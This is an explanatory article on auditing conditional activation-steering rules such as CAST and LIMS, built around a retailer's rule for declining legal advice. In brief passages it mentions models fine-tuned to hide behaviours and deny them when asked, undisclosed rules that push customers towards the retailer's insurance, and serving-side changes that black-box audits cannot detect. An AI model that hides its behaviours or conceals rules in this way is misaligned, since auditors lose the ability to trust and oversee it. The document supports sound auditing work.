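# Auditing conditional steering rules in language models

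## What a conditional steering rule is and what an auditor must establish

A conditional steering rule changes a language model's responses only when a chosen concept is present in the conversation. As the model runs, a detector scores how strongly the concept shows up in the numbers the model computes from a message. If the score passes a set threshold, the rule adds a fixed list of numbers to the computation, which pushes the response towards a chosen behaviour. The basic form of the technique changes neither the model's trained parameters nor the text of the prompt.

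*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one version, CAST, mainly to make models refuse selected kinds of request. *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation* (Kalajdzievski, 2025) introduced another, LIMS, to program statements of the form "if P then Q" into a model. Kalajdzievski calls the result transparent because one can examine the part that detects P separately from the part that produces Q.

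An online retailer might not want its customer-service assistant to act as a lawyer, so its engineers install the rule "if the user asks for legal advice, decline and refer them to a lawyer". If a customer asks whether she could sue over a faulty heater, the assistant should politely decline and suggest she see a lawyer, but it should still give an ordinary answer to a customer who asks where a parcel is. An auditor, here anyone who must decide whether to trust the rule, has to find out whether it makes the assistant respond this way to requests for legal advice and leaves its other answers unchanged.

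### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes an updated list for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. An activation is the list that a given layer computes for a given token. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) arranges a layer's activations in a table with one row per token.

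Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A 20-token complaint about a late parcel therefore produces a table of 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers, before the first word of the reply.

A layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result back to the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing. Layers take information out of it through weighted sums and put information in by addition, so it serves as a channel between them. What one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer removes it.

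This makes steering possible. If an engineer adds a list of numbers to the stream halfway up the stack, the later layers receive it just as they receive the output of any earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space of activations, together with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour. So there is no general reason to expect the 2,000th number in an activation to mean something by itself. Researchers instead look for meaning in directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers.

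### From two sets of examples to a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that an engineer adds to activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. The commonest recipe needs two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The engineer runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

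Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and averaged (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) over examples of declining and (0.1, 0.2, 0.0) over examples of answering. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector, (0.8, 0.0, −0.4). Its second number is zero because that number is the same in both averages. The vector includes every difference between the averages, even those the engineer didn't mean to include.

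The choice of examples therefore matters a lot. To make a vector for refusal, Lee and colleagues took 100 everyday instructions and attached typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. The same instructions appear on both sides, so their topics should largely cancel and leave the difference between refusing and complying. Some other methods train a classifier on the activations, but nearly all start from a contrast of this kind.

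To use the vector, the engineer replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α is the strength. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which v has length one and is added at every token position in a single middle layer. A negative strength reverses the direction of steering. Too little strength has no visible effect, and too much can make the text incoherent.

If the refusal vector were added to every input, the assistant would tend to decline both the question about the faulty heater and the question about the parcel. Reducing the vector's strength does not solve this, because it also weakens the push towards refusing legal questions. Lee and colleagues say they added a condition because the vector alone does not discriminate between inputs. Steering can also change behaviours that nobody meant to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026)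 notes that developers usually look for side effects only after steering, and then on a few measures picked by hand.

A steering rule joins the vector to a detector. In the retailer's case, the engineers would collect requests for legal advice and other messages, and derive a second direction from them. The detector scores each incoming activation by comparing it with this direction. If the score is above a threshold (in some layers, below it), the rule fires and adds the first vector, called the behaviour vector. CAST makes this a yes-or-no decision. *GAPS* (2026) describes newer methods that steer more strongly as the score rises.

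### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple form of it, in which an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept the model has detected. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation might lie far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak", and possibly also along one for "Matterhorn".

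A steering rule relies on the linear representation hypothesis in two ways. The detector works only if requests for legal advice lie further along some direction than other messages do, and the behaviour vector works only if moving the activations along another direction makes the model decline and refer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) criticises the literature for often conflating these two requirements. Being able to read a concept from the activations does not show that the model uses it in producing its output. This may not matter much for the detector, which only has to read the concept, but it means that an accurate detector is no evidence that the behaviour vector will work.

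Kalajdzievski states the hypothesis for every concept in a formally defined space and to any desired accuracy, but one rule about legal advice requires far less. The survey separates a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent only some features this way. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it allows for features that are not represented as directions. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) makes only the working assumption that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for steering to be useful.

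An auditor need not take a side. The survey proposes that any claim of this kind should name the model, the place in the model, the concept and the set of inputs, which makes the hypothesis testable. The retailer's auditor must check whether legal advice, as the retailer defines it, lies along a direction at this layer of this model for the sort of messages its customers send. Success with sentiment in one model, or with refusal in another, is not enough to establish this.

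### Other ways to keep an assistant out of legal matters

The retailer could have pursued the same aim with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before every conversation, or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of assistants declining customers' requests for legal advice. As Ostermann and colleagues describe it, prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer computes), and steering changes the activations.

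With a system prompt, the auditor can read the instruction in plain English, but it is much harder to see how the model gets from the instruction to the response. If the assistant explains tenancy law to a customer, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the model didn't treat the question as a request for legal advice, or treated it as one and answered anyway. Fine-tuning leaves the same ambiguity. The auditor may obtain the training examples and compare the weights before and after, but fine-tuning can change billions of numbers, and none of them is marked as the part that deals with legal advice.

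The parts of a steering rule are easier to check separately. The rule consists of two vectors, a threshold, a strength and a list of layers, and the operator can log the detector's score for every message. If the assistant explained tenancy law while the score was below the threshold, the detector missed the request. If the score was above it, the detector caught the request but the behaviour vector failed. The operator can also switch the rule off and run the same message again.

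A steering rule is "transparent" only in a limited sense. Its parts can be separated and measured, but a detector's condition is a list of several thousand numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at it that it concerns legal advice. The condition in a system prompt is a sentence that anyone can read. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that prompting generally controls models better than steering, so the case for a steering rule rests more on inspection than on performance.

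### Five claims to test

Whoever offers the retailer's rule as trustworthy is making five claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

1. The rule fires when the concept is present, and only then. It can go wrong through a false firing, when it fires on a message that does not ask for legal advice, or through a missed firing, when it stays off for one that does. The most informative messages are near-miss prompts, such as "my lawyer needs a copy of the invoice", which resemble the concept without containing it. Someone also has to settle what counts. A customer who asks how long the law gives her to return a heater may want legal advice or may want the returns policy, and no test of the detector can decide that for the retailer.

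2. Once the rule fires, the model behaves as stated. The stated behaviour has two halves here, to decline and to refer. If the engineers built the behaviour vector from plain refusals, nothing in it need have to do with lawyers, and the assistant might simply decline. It might also decline in its first sentence and give the advice in its second. Nor does success on one message guarantee success on the next: *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which a vector that makes sense on some inputs fails or even reverses on others.

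3. The vector carries the concept on its label. The label "legal advice" records what the engineers intended. If their legal examples were long and formal and the others short and chatty, the detector may respond mainly to formality. It would then pass any test whose prompts share the same flaw and fail with real customers, which is why good results on the first two claims do not make this one redundant. The behaviour vector is open to the same doubt.

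4. No other rule is present. An undisclosed rule is conditional behaviour, in the model or in the software that serves it, which nobody has told the auditor about. The assistant might, for instance, recommend the retailer's own insurance whenever a customer mentions a breakage. Asking the model is not a reliable check. For *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing techniques, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned models to carry hidden behaviours, which the models do not confess when asked, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes them.

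5. The system in service is the one that the auditor tested. The provider may have changed the threshold, dropped the rule or moved to a newer model since the audit. A new model is a serious matter, because steering vectors are specific to the model they come from, as *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) points out. The provider may also have put a merged rule into service, one written into the weights, which leaves no separate detector to log or switch off.

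The evidence an auditor can gather depends on access. White-box access lets an auditor inspect weights and activations, while black-box access allows only sending prompts and reading outputs. Black-box access helps establish the second claim and the overall effect of the first, but it is weakest for the last two. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives an argument for this. Suppose a model assigns probabilities P to the possible next tokens, and let Q be any other set of probabilities over the tokens that have nonzero probability under P. If serving software adds the logarithm of Q/P to the model's score for each token, the resulting probabilities are exactly Q. A different model whose weights yield Q without this adjustment would produce outputs with the same probabilities, so an auditor cannot distinguish the two from any number of outputs.

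The proof covers software that adjusts the final scores, and Camargo extends it by analogy to hidden prompts and activation steering. The extension seems reasonable. An assistant that correctly sends customers to a lawyer might be running the audited rule, but it could equally be following a system prompt or have been fine-tuned. To tell these apart, the auditor needs something beyond the replies, such as a reference copy of the system to run alongside, instruments inside the serving software, or attestation (cryptographic proof of what software is running).

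## How the rule is built and what its parts show

An auditor with white-box access can ask for the rule itself, but to interpret it she has to know how the engineers made it. CAST and LIMS compute their vectors differently, check the condition at different times and leave different records.

### Conditional Activation Steering (CAST)

The engineers begin with example prompts for the condition. To make a detector for "legal opinion", Lee and colleagues took 1,300 everyday instructions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five versions of each, one each about legal matters, health, sex, hate speech and crime. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" in the legal version. Each version had to keep the original's first word and approximate length, so the versions should differ mainly in subject. For training, they used 700 legal prompts as positive examples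 and 3,500 prompts, drawn from the other four subjects and the unchanged originals, as negative examples.

The engineers then run the model on every prompt and, at each layer, average the activations of all the prompt's tokens, which gives one list of numbers per prompt. They subtract the overall mean from each list and find the direction along which the lists vary most, called the first principal component. The detector compares messages with this direction, c. The behaviour vector v comes from the same procedure, except that the averages cover only the tokens of the refusing or complying opening.

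The first principal component is the direction of greatest spread, whatever causes the spread. If the prompts varied more in length or tone than in subject, c could reflect length or tone instead. Matched wording makes this less likely. Lee and colleagues warn that averaging over all tokens can introduce length-related biases when the prompts are long.

To score a message, CAST takes the part of the activation h that lies along c, called the projection, and computes the cosine of the angle between h and that projection. The projection equals (c·h / c·c)c, where c·h means multiplying the matching numbers of the two lists and adding up the results. Substituting this into the formula for the cosine gives

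score = |c·h| / (|c| |h|)

The formula takes the absolute value of c·h, so an activation that points along c gets the same score as one that points equally far in the opposite direction. Legal prompts can therefore score higher than other prompts at one layer and lower at the next, which is why the rule sometimes fires when the score is below its threshold. In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through the tanh function, which compresses large numbers and barely changes small ones, so the formula holds only approximately.

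A grid search then chooses where and how to apply the test. It records every training prompt's score at each layer in the first half of the model, tries many combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keeps the combination with the best F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct firings / (2 × correct firings + false firings + missed firings)

A detector that makes no mistakes has an F1 of 1. The engineers choose the strength and the layers for the behaviour vector by hand.

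For legal opinion in Llama 3.1 8B, the search chose layer 4 and a score below 0.03. When the rule fires, it adds a different refusal vector at each layer from 17 to 24, with a strength of 1.7. In a small Qwen model, the legal detector works at layer 6 and fires above 0.035. A cosine of 0.03 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, so the activation is almost at right angles to c. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. The decision depends on small differences, and Lee and colleagues call the method "highly sensitive" to its settings. A threshold also means little outside its own model, since useful values lay between 0 and 0.1 for one model, while the harmfulness detector in another needed 0.4 to 0.6.

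Engineers can combine or negate conditions. A rule such as "if hate speech or legal opinion, refuse" runs two detectors, each with its own layer and threshold, and fires if either condition is met. To negate a condition, engineers reverse the threshold comparison, so the rule fires on exactly the messages that did not trigger it before. This can confine an assistant to one subject, for example by making it refuse everything that is not about health.

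A setting in the published code specifies whether the threshold is "smaller" or "larger" than the score. "Smaller" therefore makes the rule fire on high scores. An auditor who took the word to describe the score would test the opposite of the installed rule.

CAST checks the condition only once, while the model first processes the prompt. If the condition is met, the rule adds the behaviour vector at every later step until the reply ends. If a customer asks how to bleed a radiator and the assistant's reply strays into her rights against the landlord, the detector won't catch this because the check has already run. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues write as though generated text could also trigger a rule, so the auditor should confirm when the check runs in the retailer's code.

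### Logical Implication Model Steering (LIMS)

Kalajdzievski puts the whole rule into one formula at a single layer, the 17th of 32 in his experiments with Mistral 7B. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens. At the end of this step, the model multiplies a list h by a table of weights W and adds the result, Wh, to the residual stream. LIMS replaces Wh with

Wh + αq·σ(pᵀh − b)

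Here p is the detector's direction, q the behaviour vector, α the strength and b the threshold. The detector's score is pᵀh, also written p·h. The function σ is a step, equal to 1 when the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Many other papers use σ for a smooth curve, which would make a different rule, so the auditor should check the definition.

To find p, Kalajdzievski averages h at the last token of each prompt, once over prompts with the concept and once over prompts without it. He then subtracts from the first average its component along the second. If the averages were (3, 1) with the concept and (2, 0) without it, he would subtract (3, 0) from (3, 1), leaving (0, 1). The average without the concept then scores exactly zero. He scales p to length one and sets the threshold to whichever positive example's score gives the best F1. He recommends choosing negative examples close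 to the positive ones, such as the same text with a few words changed.

The behaviour vector q compares two groups of prompts that both contain the concept. For the retailer, these would be requests for legal advice that the assistant already refers to a lawyer and those that it answers. q is the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second. This should suit "decline and refer" better than a vector built from refusals of everyday instructions, provided that the assistant sometimes refers people already. There may be few good examples to use. In two of Kalajdzievski's tasks, the unsteered model behaved correctly on only 15 and 17 of the training examples, and the behaviour vector relied on those. Where there are none, he adds an instruction to the prompt to bring out the behaviour and records the resulting activations.

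He sets α by trying values between 0.2 and 10 and keeping the one that most often produces the behaviour on training prompts with the concept. He chooses this value without considering its effect on other prompts.

Although p and q come from the last token of each prompt, the formula operates on every token, so it can start and stop steering within a single reply. CAST in its basic form cannot do this. Kalajdzievski expects the effect to be strongest near the end of the prompt, because scores usually fall quickly at earlier tokens. An auditor will find one decision per token in a LIMS log, compared with one per message in a CAST log.

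LIMS can also express "and" by multiplying detector outputs. In a toy customer-service task, Kalajdzievski wrote rules of the form "if the customer wants a refund and the item is damaged, apologise and start a return". Each detector outputs 1 or 0, so the product is 1 only when both conditions hold, and the operator can still log each detector's score.

### Merging the rule into the weights

Kalajdzievski's merged rule drops the step function and the threshold, so it adds αq multiplied by the score itself. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so q(pᵀh) equals (qpᵀ)h, where qpᵀ is a table containing every product of a number in q and a number in p. With α folded into q, the layer computes

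(W + qpᵀ)h

The engineers add the table to W once and ship the result as ordinary weights. If p and q have 4,096 numbers each, the engineers use 8,192 numbers to alter W, which has nearly 16.8 million.

Without a threshold, the merged rule acts on every input in proportion to pᵀh. A near-miss prompt with half the usual score gets half the usual push, and a negative score pushes the model away from the behaviour. Kalajdzievski argues that scores stay close to zero when the concept is absent and that models tolerate small disturbances. But when the model had to say whether an answer contained invented information, it passed about 80% of the sound answers under the rule with a threshold and only 30% under the merged rule.

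He concedes "a slight reduction in interpretability", but the loss is considerable for an auditor, who can no longer tell whether the rule missed a request or caught it and failed to redirect it. An operator who kept p can still compute the score alongside the model, and one who kept the original W can recover the merged table by subtraction.

### Rules that act by degrees

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the steering strength. The method, DSAS, uses three sets of examples: source examples of what the engineers want to steer away from, target examples of what they want instead, and neutral control examples that should stay unchanged. The target examples shape only the steering. At each layer, the gate is the output of a logistic regression (a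 standard method for estimating the probability that an item belongs to one of two groups) trained to separate source from control examples.

The table gives invented scores for four messages and shows what fraction of the behaviour vector each kind of rule would add. The threshold is 0.5, and the graded gate rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around that score.

| Message | Score | Rule with a threshold | Graded gate | Merged rule |
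|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I sue over this heater?" | 0.90 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| "My lawyer needs a copy of the invoice" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| "Where is my parcel?" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "Lovely service, thank you" | −0.20 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

A gate value of 0.27 turns steering partly on, so the auditor must decide how much steering counts as a false firing. She must also decide how to combine the gate values, because DSAS computes one for each token at each steered layer, which gives 160 values for twenty tokens and eight layers.

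Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues say that DSAS improves interpretability by identifying which tokens need steering and how much. The log is more detailed, but because they have no labels for individual tokens, they train each gate on averages over whole texts and then apply it token by token. A high value on the word "lease" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the word needs steering. They also note that a gate may stay near 0.5 at layers where the regression separates the sets poorly, unless the engineers skip those layers. Such a layer would give every message about half the steering. In a further version, they train the gate and the steering together, so the gate no longer comes from a separate test of whether a text belongs to the source set.

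Another design drops the detector's direction. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that condensing many examples into one vector can lose information. Their method, K-CAST, stores the activation of every training example, finds the stored examples nearest to a new input and takes a majority vote. An auditor could read the texts that decided the vote, which is easier than interpreting 4,096 numbers, but would have to treat the whole collection of examples as part of the rule. K-CAST, as they use it, also steers every input one way or the other, depending on the vote.

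*GAPS* adds a decision for each number in the activation. The methods above add the whole behaviour vector once the rule acts, even to numbers that carry no information about the concept. GAPS keeps the CAST or DSAS gate and puts two filters behind it:

h ← h + α × gate × (filter 1 × filter 2 × v)

The engineers compute the first filter once. For each position in the activation, they estimate how often a random unwanted example has a higher value there than a random wanted one. A result of 0.5 means the position carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, the filter keeps only positions whose result lies outside roughly 0.39 to 0.61.

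The second filter runs separately at every token. It models the values at each position as two bell curves, one for unwanted examples and one for wanted examples, and allows steering only if the current value is more probable under the unwanted curve. The calculation assumes in advance that unwanted and wanted examples are equally likely. *GAPS* lists this as a limitation, since most text in an ordinary service is harmless.

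The extra filters can improve results. With a cap on the loss of general ability, GAPS cut one model's toxic replies from 6.5% to 0.5%, while DSAS alone cut them to 3.5%. But the filters also make the rule harder to audit, because it no longer has a fixed behaviour vector. The vector it adds depends on which positions the filters leave open, and these can change with every token. Logging the open positions helps little, because a single position need not mean anything by itself, as Elhage and colleagues' point about rotation implies.

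### Conditions written as code

Goodfire, an interpretability company, documents a programming interface in which the condition is a line of code. The developer searches for a feature, an internal signal with a label such as "whales", and then sets other features whenever it passes a threshold. In the documentation's example, the model talks like a pirate if the whale feature exceeds 0.75. The retailer's rule might look like this:

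set_when(legal_advice > 0.75, {refer_to_lawyer: 0.4})

Developers can compare one feature with another and join conditions with "and" or "or". They can also have the system stop generating or run their own function when a condition is met. Another tool writes the condition from a plain-English description.

This comes closest to a rule that anyone can read, but only the names are readable. A variable called legal_advice holds whatever feature the search returned, and the documentation's whale example takes the top result. If the retailer used the automatic tool, the auditor needs both the English description and the condition the tool produced, because they may not match.

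### The retailer's rule on paper

Suppose the retailer's engineers choose CAST. For the detector, they collect customers' requests for legal advice and a second set of other messages, including near-miss prompts. For the behaviour vector, they take a range of customer messages and give each one two openings, such as "I can't advise on that, but a lawyer could" and "Yes, you're entitled to". They compute the vectors and run the grid search. If it arrived at the settings that Lee and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, the rule would be:

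if the score at layer 4 is below 0.03, add 1.7 × v₁₇ at layer 17, 1.7 × v₁₈ at layer 18, and so on up to layer 24

A question about suing over the heater might score 0.021 and trigger the rule, while a question about a parcel might score 0.044 and not trigger it. The rule consists of one list of numbers for the detector and eight for the behaviour, 36,864 numbers in all, plus a few settings. This is far smaller than the model's eight billion weights, and the auditor can ask for all of it.

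| What to request | What it lets the auditor check |
|---|---|
| The detector's examples, with and without the concept, and the instructions that produced them | What the engineers counted as legal advice, and whether the sets differ in anything else |
| The behaviour examples, with and without the behaviour | Whether they include the referral as well as the refusal, and how many there are |
| Both vectors, for every layer that uses them | Whether the vectors really come from these examples |
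| The layers, and the exact place within each | Where to attach instruments when repeating the tests |
| The threshold and the direction of comparison | Which side of the threshold fires the rule, and how close ordinary messages come to it |
| The strength, and how the engineers chose it | Whether they considered the effect on messages without the concept |
| The token positions that the detector reads and the vector changes | Whether one legal question still counts in a long conversation |
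| When the system checks the condition | Whether the rule can respond to the assistant's own words |

Some designs require the auditor to collect more information. For DSAS, the auditor needs each gate's weights and its accuracy at each layer. GAPS requires the first filter and the averages and variances used in the second. K-CAST requires the stored activations and the number of neighbours that vote. For a merged rule, the auditor should ask for p, q and the original W.

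With the examples and the model, the auditor can rebuild the vectors and compare them with the ones supplied. A rebuilt vector may come out reversed, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. This does not affect CAST's detector, whose score does not depend on the sign, but it does matter for the behaviour vector. Adding a reversed refusal vector is the same as subtracting the original, which makes a model less likely to refuse.

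### The case for transparency and its limit

Kalajdzievski promises "transparent and interpretable adjustments", and his argument is more specific than the phrase suggests. Because the detector and the behaviour vector are separate, one can measure how well each works and predict the result:

share of requests handled as stated = (share that fire the rule) × (share of those that the vector steers successfully) + (share that do not fire it but that the model handles as stated anyway)

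Suppose the retailer's detector fires on 90% of requests for legal advice, the vector succeeds on 80% of those, and the assistant correctly refers another 2% of all requests without help. The formula predicts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.02, or 74%. The engineers could gain more by improving the vector, because perfecting it would add 18 points, while perfecting the detector would add at most 8. The formula treats the rule as though it acted only on the last token of the prompt. In Kalajdzievski's experiments, the predictions were mostly close to the measured results.

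Lee and colleagues make a similar case for CAST, which they compare to programming. They want developers to be able to give a model precise rules and be confident it will follow them. Their software lets users review the scores behind each decision.

Despite these advantages, a readable formula does not show that p tracks the named concept. According to Kalajdzievski, example data define the concept in practice. "Legal advice" therefore means whatever separates the engineers' two sets of examples. If the sets were separated by message length, the formula would look the same.

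His results show how easily this can happen. Detectors of invented information worked best in the earliest layers, although judging whether an answer is true should require processing that happens in later ones. He suspected a shortcut and found that answer length alone could classify 85% of the cases correctly. The detector in his main experiments, at layer 17, was about 84% accurate on the test set. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that it measured anything better than length, though it doesn't prove that it measured length. He suspects similar shortcuts elsewhere, such as the presence of numerals in a test for maths questions.

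The published legal detector for Llama 3.1 8B works at layer 4 of 32, so the same suspicion applies to it, and the published examples do not remove that suspicion. The legal prompts that Lee and colleagues print are requests for three aspects of copyright law, a summary of intellectual property law and a creative summary of a court ruling. None is a request for advice. A detector that responded only to legal vocabulary would separate these prompts from the others very well. In the retailer's shop, it might fire on "my lawyer needs a copy of the invoice" but not when a customer asks "can they really refuse to take it back?"

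## Testing when the rule fires

The auditor needs messages that ask for legal advice in everyday words, and others that use legal vocabulary for some other purpose, to find out which of the two the retailer's detector responds to. She also needs many ordinary messages to measure how often the rule fires by mistake. Few of a shop's customers ask for legal advice, so even a small error rate on everyone else can produce more false firings than correct ones.

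### Deciding what counts as legal advice

The retailer should write down the concept before anyone looks at a score, so that people aren't tempted to adjust the definition until the rule looks right. A workable definition might be "the customer wants to know what the law allows or requires in her own situation". The retailer then has to decide borderline cases. For example, it might count "how long does the law give me to return this heater?" but not "how long do I have to return it?"

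Two people should label the test messages separately. If they disagree on 10% of the near-miss prompts, an error rate of 3% on those prompts means little, because switching labellers would change the result by more than that. The auditor can put messages that remain disputed in a separate group and report how often the rule fires on them, without counting any of those firings as right or wrong.

She must also decide whether to count errors per message or per token, since a LIMS rule is evaluated separately at every token. If a detector fired wrongly on one token in a thousand, and these errors were independent, a 200-token message would have an 18% chance of at least one false firing. Errors on neighbouring tokens probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but a per-token rate can still make a rule look much more reliable than customers would find it.

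### Building the test prompts

The test set needs requests for legal advice, ordinary messages and near-miss prompts. None should come from the engineers' own collection, or from the same language model given the same instructions, because such prompts are likely to share any flaws in the training examples. Good sources include customer emails from before the rule existed and requests that staff write from short scenarios, such as "your heater has broken after 13 months and the shop won't help".

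Some of the genuine requests should contain no legal words, to test for missed firings. Near-miss prompts test whether the rule fires when it shouldn't. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, used a language model to generate them. The model listed phrases related to each concept, kept those with more than one meaning, and wrote texts that used the other meaning. For the retailer, this method would produce messages about phone cases, suits, court shoes and trial subscriptions.

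Those are fairly easy, because the subject is not law at all. A customer who has ordered a textbook on contract law, or whose lawyer needs an invoice, presents a harder case. The auditor can make the comparison sharper with pairs that differ by only a few words:

- "My lawyer needs a copy of the invoice" and "Do I need a lawyer to dispute the invoice?"
- "The warranty card is missing" and "Is the warranty still valid without the card?"

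The second pair also shows how much the retailer's definition matters, since the answer might lie in the warranty's terms or in consumer law.

Subjects close in meaning to the rule's own subject deserve particular attention. Lee and colleagues confined a model to one subject by making it refuse everything else. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and across subjects it worked better the more the chosen one differed in meaning from the others. Legal questions overlap with questions about warranties, insurance, credit and complaints, all of which a shop receives every day.

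### What CAST's refusal test measured

In the main published test of CAST, Lee and colleagues built a rule to make a model refuse harmful requests and tried it in seven models. They used 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The table shows the share of prompts that four of the models refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with the rule.

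| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always on | Harmful, with rule | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, always on | Harmless, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

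In the small Qwen model, the rule raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7%, and on harmless prompts only from 0% to 2.2%. The detector is clearly useful, since the same vector without it made the model refuse nearly everything. But these are refusal rates, and the first of the five claims is about how often the rule fires.

The firing rate and the refusal rate can differ a great deal. The small Qwen model refused 206 of the 450 harmful prompts without steering and 408 with the rule. It refused all 450 with the vector always on, so presumably every firing led to a refusal. If the detector fired only on prompts that the model would otherwise have answered, it fired 202 times. If it fired on every prompt the model refused, it fired 408 times. The results are compatible with a firing rate anywhere from 45% to 91%.

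The same reasoning narrows the range for the false-firing rate on harmless prompts. The model refused 11 of the 500 harmless prompts under the rule and none without steering, so the detector fired at least 11 times. The always-on vector failed to produce a refusal on 18 of the 500, so the detector could have fired on any of those without causing a refusal. The false-firing rate was therefore between 2.2% and 5.8%.

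In Danube 3, the vector produced refusals on only 77.1% of harmful prompts even when it was always on, so even a perfect detector would have looked mediocre if judged by refusal rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect refusal vector can fail even when the rule fires correctly. In the large Qwen model, the rule led to ten more refusals of harmful prompts than the always-on vector did. The rule cannot have applied the vector to more prompts than always-on steering did, so on some prompts the vector must have removed a refusal or changed its wording enough that it was not counted.

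The counting method also adds errors. A reply counted as a refusal if a classifier labelled it one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal", "harm" and "don't know". This method would count "Sorry your parcel is late, it will arrive on Tuesday" as a refusal. It would also count "It would be illegal for the shop to turn you away", which is the kind of advice the retailer wants to prevent.

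The prompts were also rather easy to tell apart. A language model wrote the harmful training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, and the harmful test prompts came from Sorry-Bench itself. The harmless prompts in both sets came from Alpaca. A typical pair was a request to explain why a company's president is "so utterly foolish" and a request for two questions about computer networking. A detector could separate many such pairs by tone, so this test gives little evidence about how it would handle a harmless prompt that sounds harmful, or a harmful one in the style of Alpaca.

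### Recording scores and drawing the error curve

The auditor can avoid most of this guesswork by logging the detector's scores. For every test message, she records the score, whether the rule fired, and the reply. She can then count how often the rule fired without interpreting the replies, and see how many messages scored close to the threshold. If the rule fires below 0.03 and ordinary messages often score 0.031, a small change in the system could make the rule fire wrongly on many of them.

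She can use the scores to examine every possible threshold. She sorts the messages by score, moves the threshold from one end to the other, and at each point calculates the share of legal requests the rule would catch and the share of other messages that would trigger it. Plotting one against the other gives the error curve, usually called an ROC curve.

The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two legal requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two other messages score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four ways to pair a legal request with another message, the legal request scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives about 0.5. If a rule fires on low scores, as the legal detector in Llama 3.1 8B does, a good detector will seem worse than guessing unless the auditor reverses the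 scores first.

The auditor should draw separate curves for ordinary messages and near-miss prompts, because a combined rate depends on how many of each she wrote. To estimate the false-firing rate in deployment, she can weight each group's rate by its share of real traffic. If near-misses make up 1% of messages and trigger the rule 30% of the time, while ordinary messages trigger it 0.1% of the time, the overall rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.4%, and near-misses cause about three-quarters of the false firings.

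### How the main detection methods compare

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in two small Google models, the two-billion and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They gave each method 144 training examples per concept and tested it on about 72 others, including near-misses. Subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it gave a mean AUROC of 0.942. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, scored 0.940, and the first principal component scored 0.652.

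CAST's detector is also a first principal component, so it may have the same weakness. This result doesn't establish this, because Wu and colleagues computed their component from individual tokens, while CAST computes its component from one average per prompt. The auditor can easily check by computing the difference of averages from the engineers' own examples and drawing both detectors' curves on her test set. If the simpler detector does clearly better, the engineers can easily improve the rule by switching to it.

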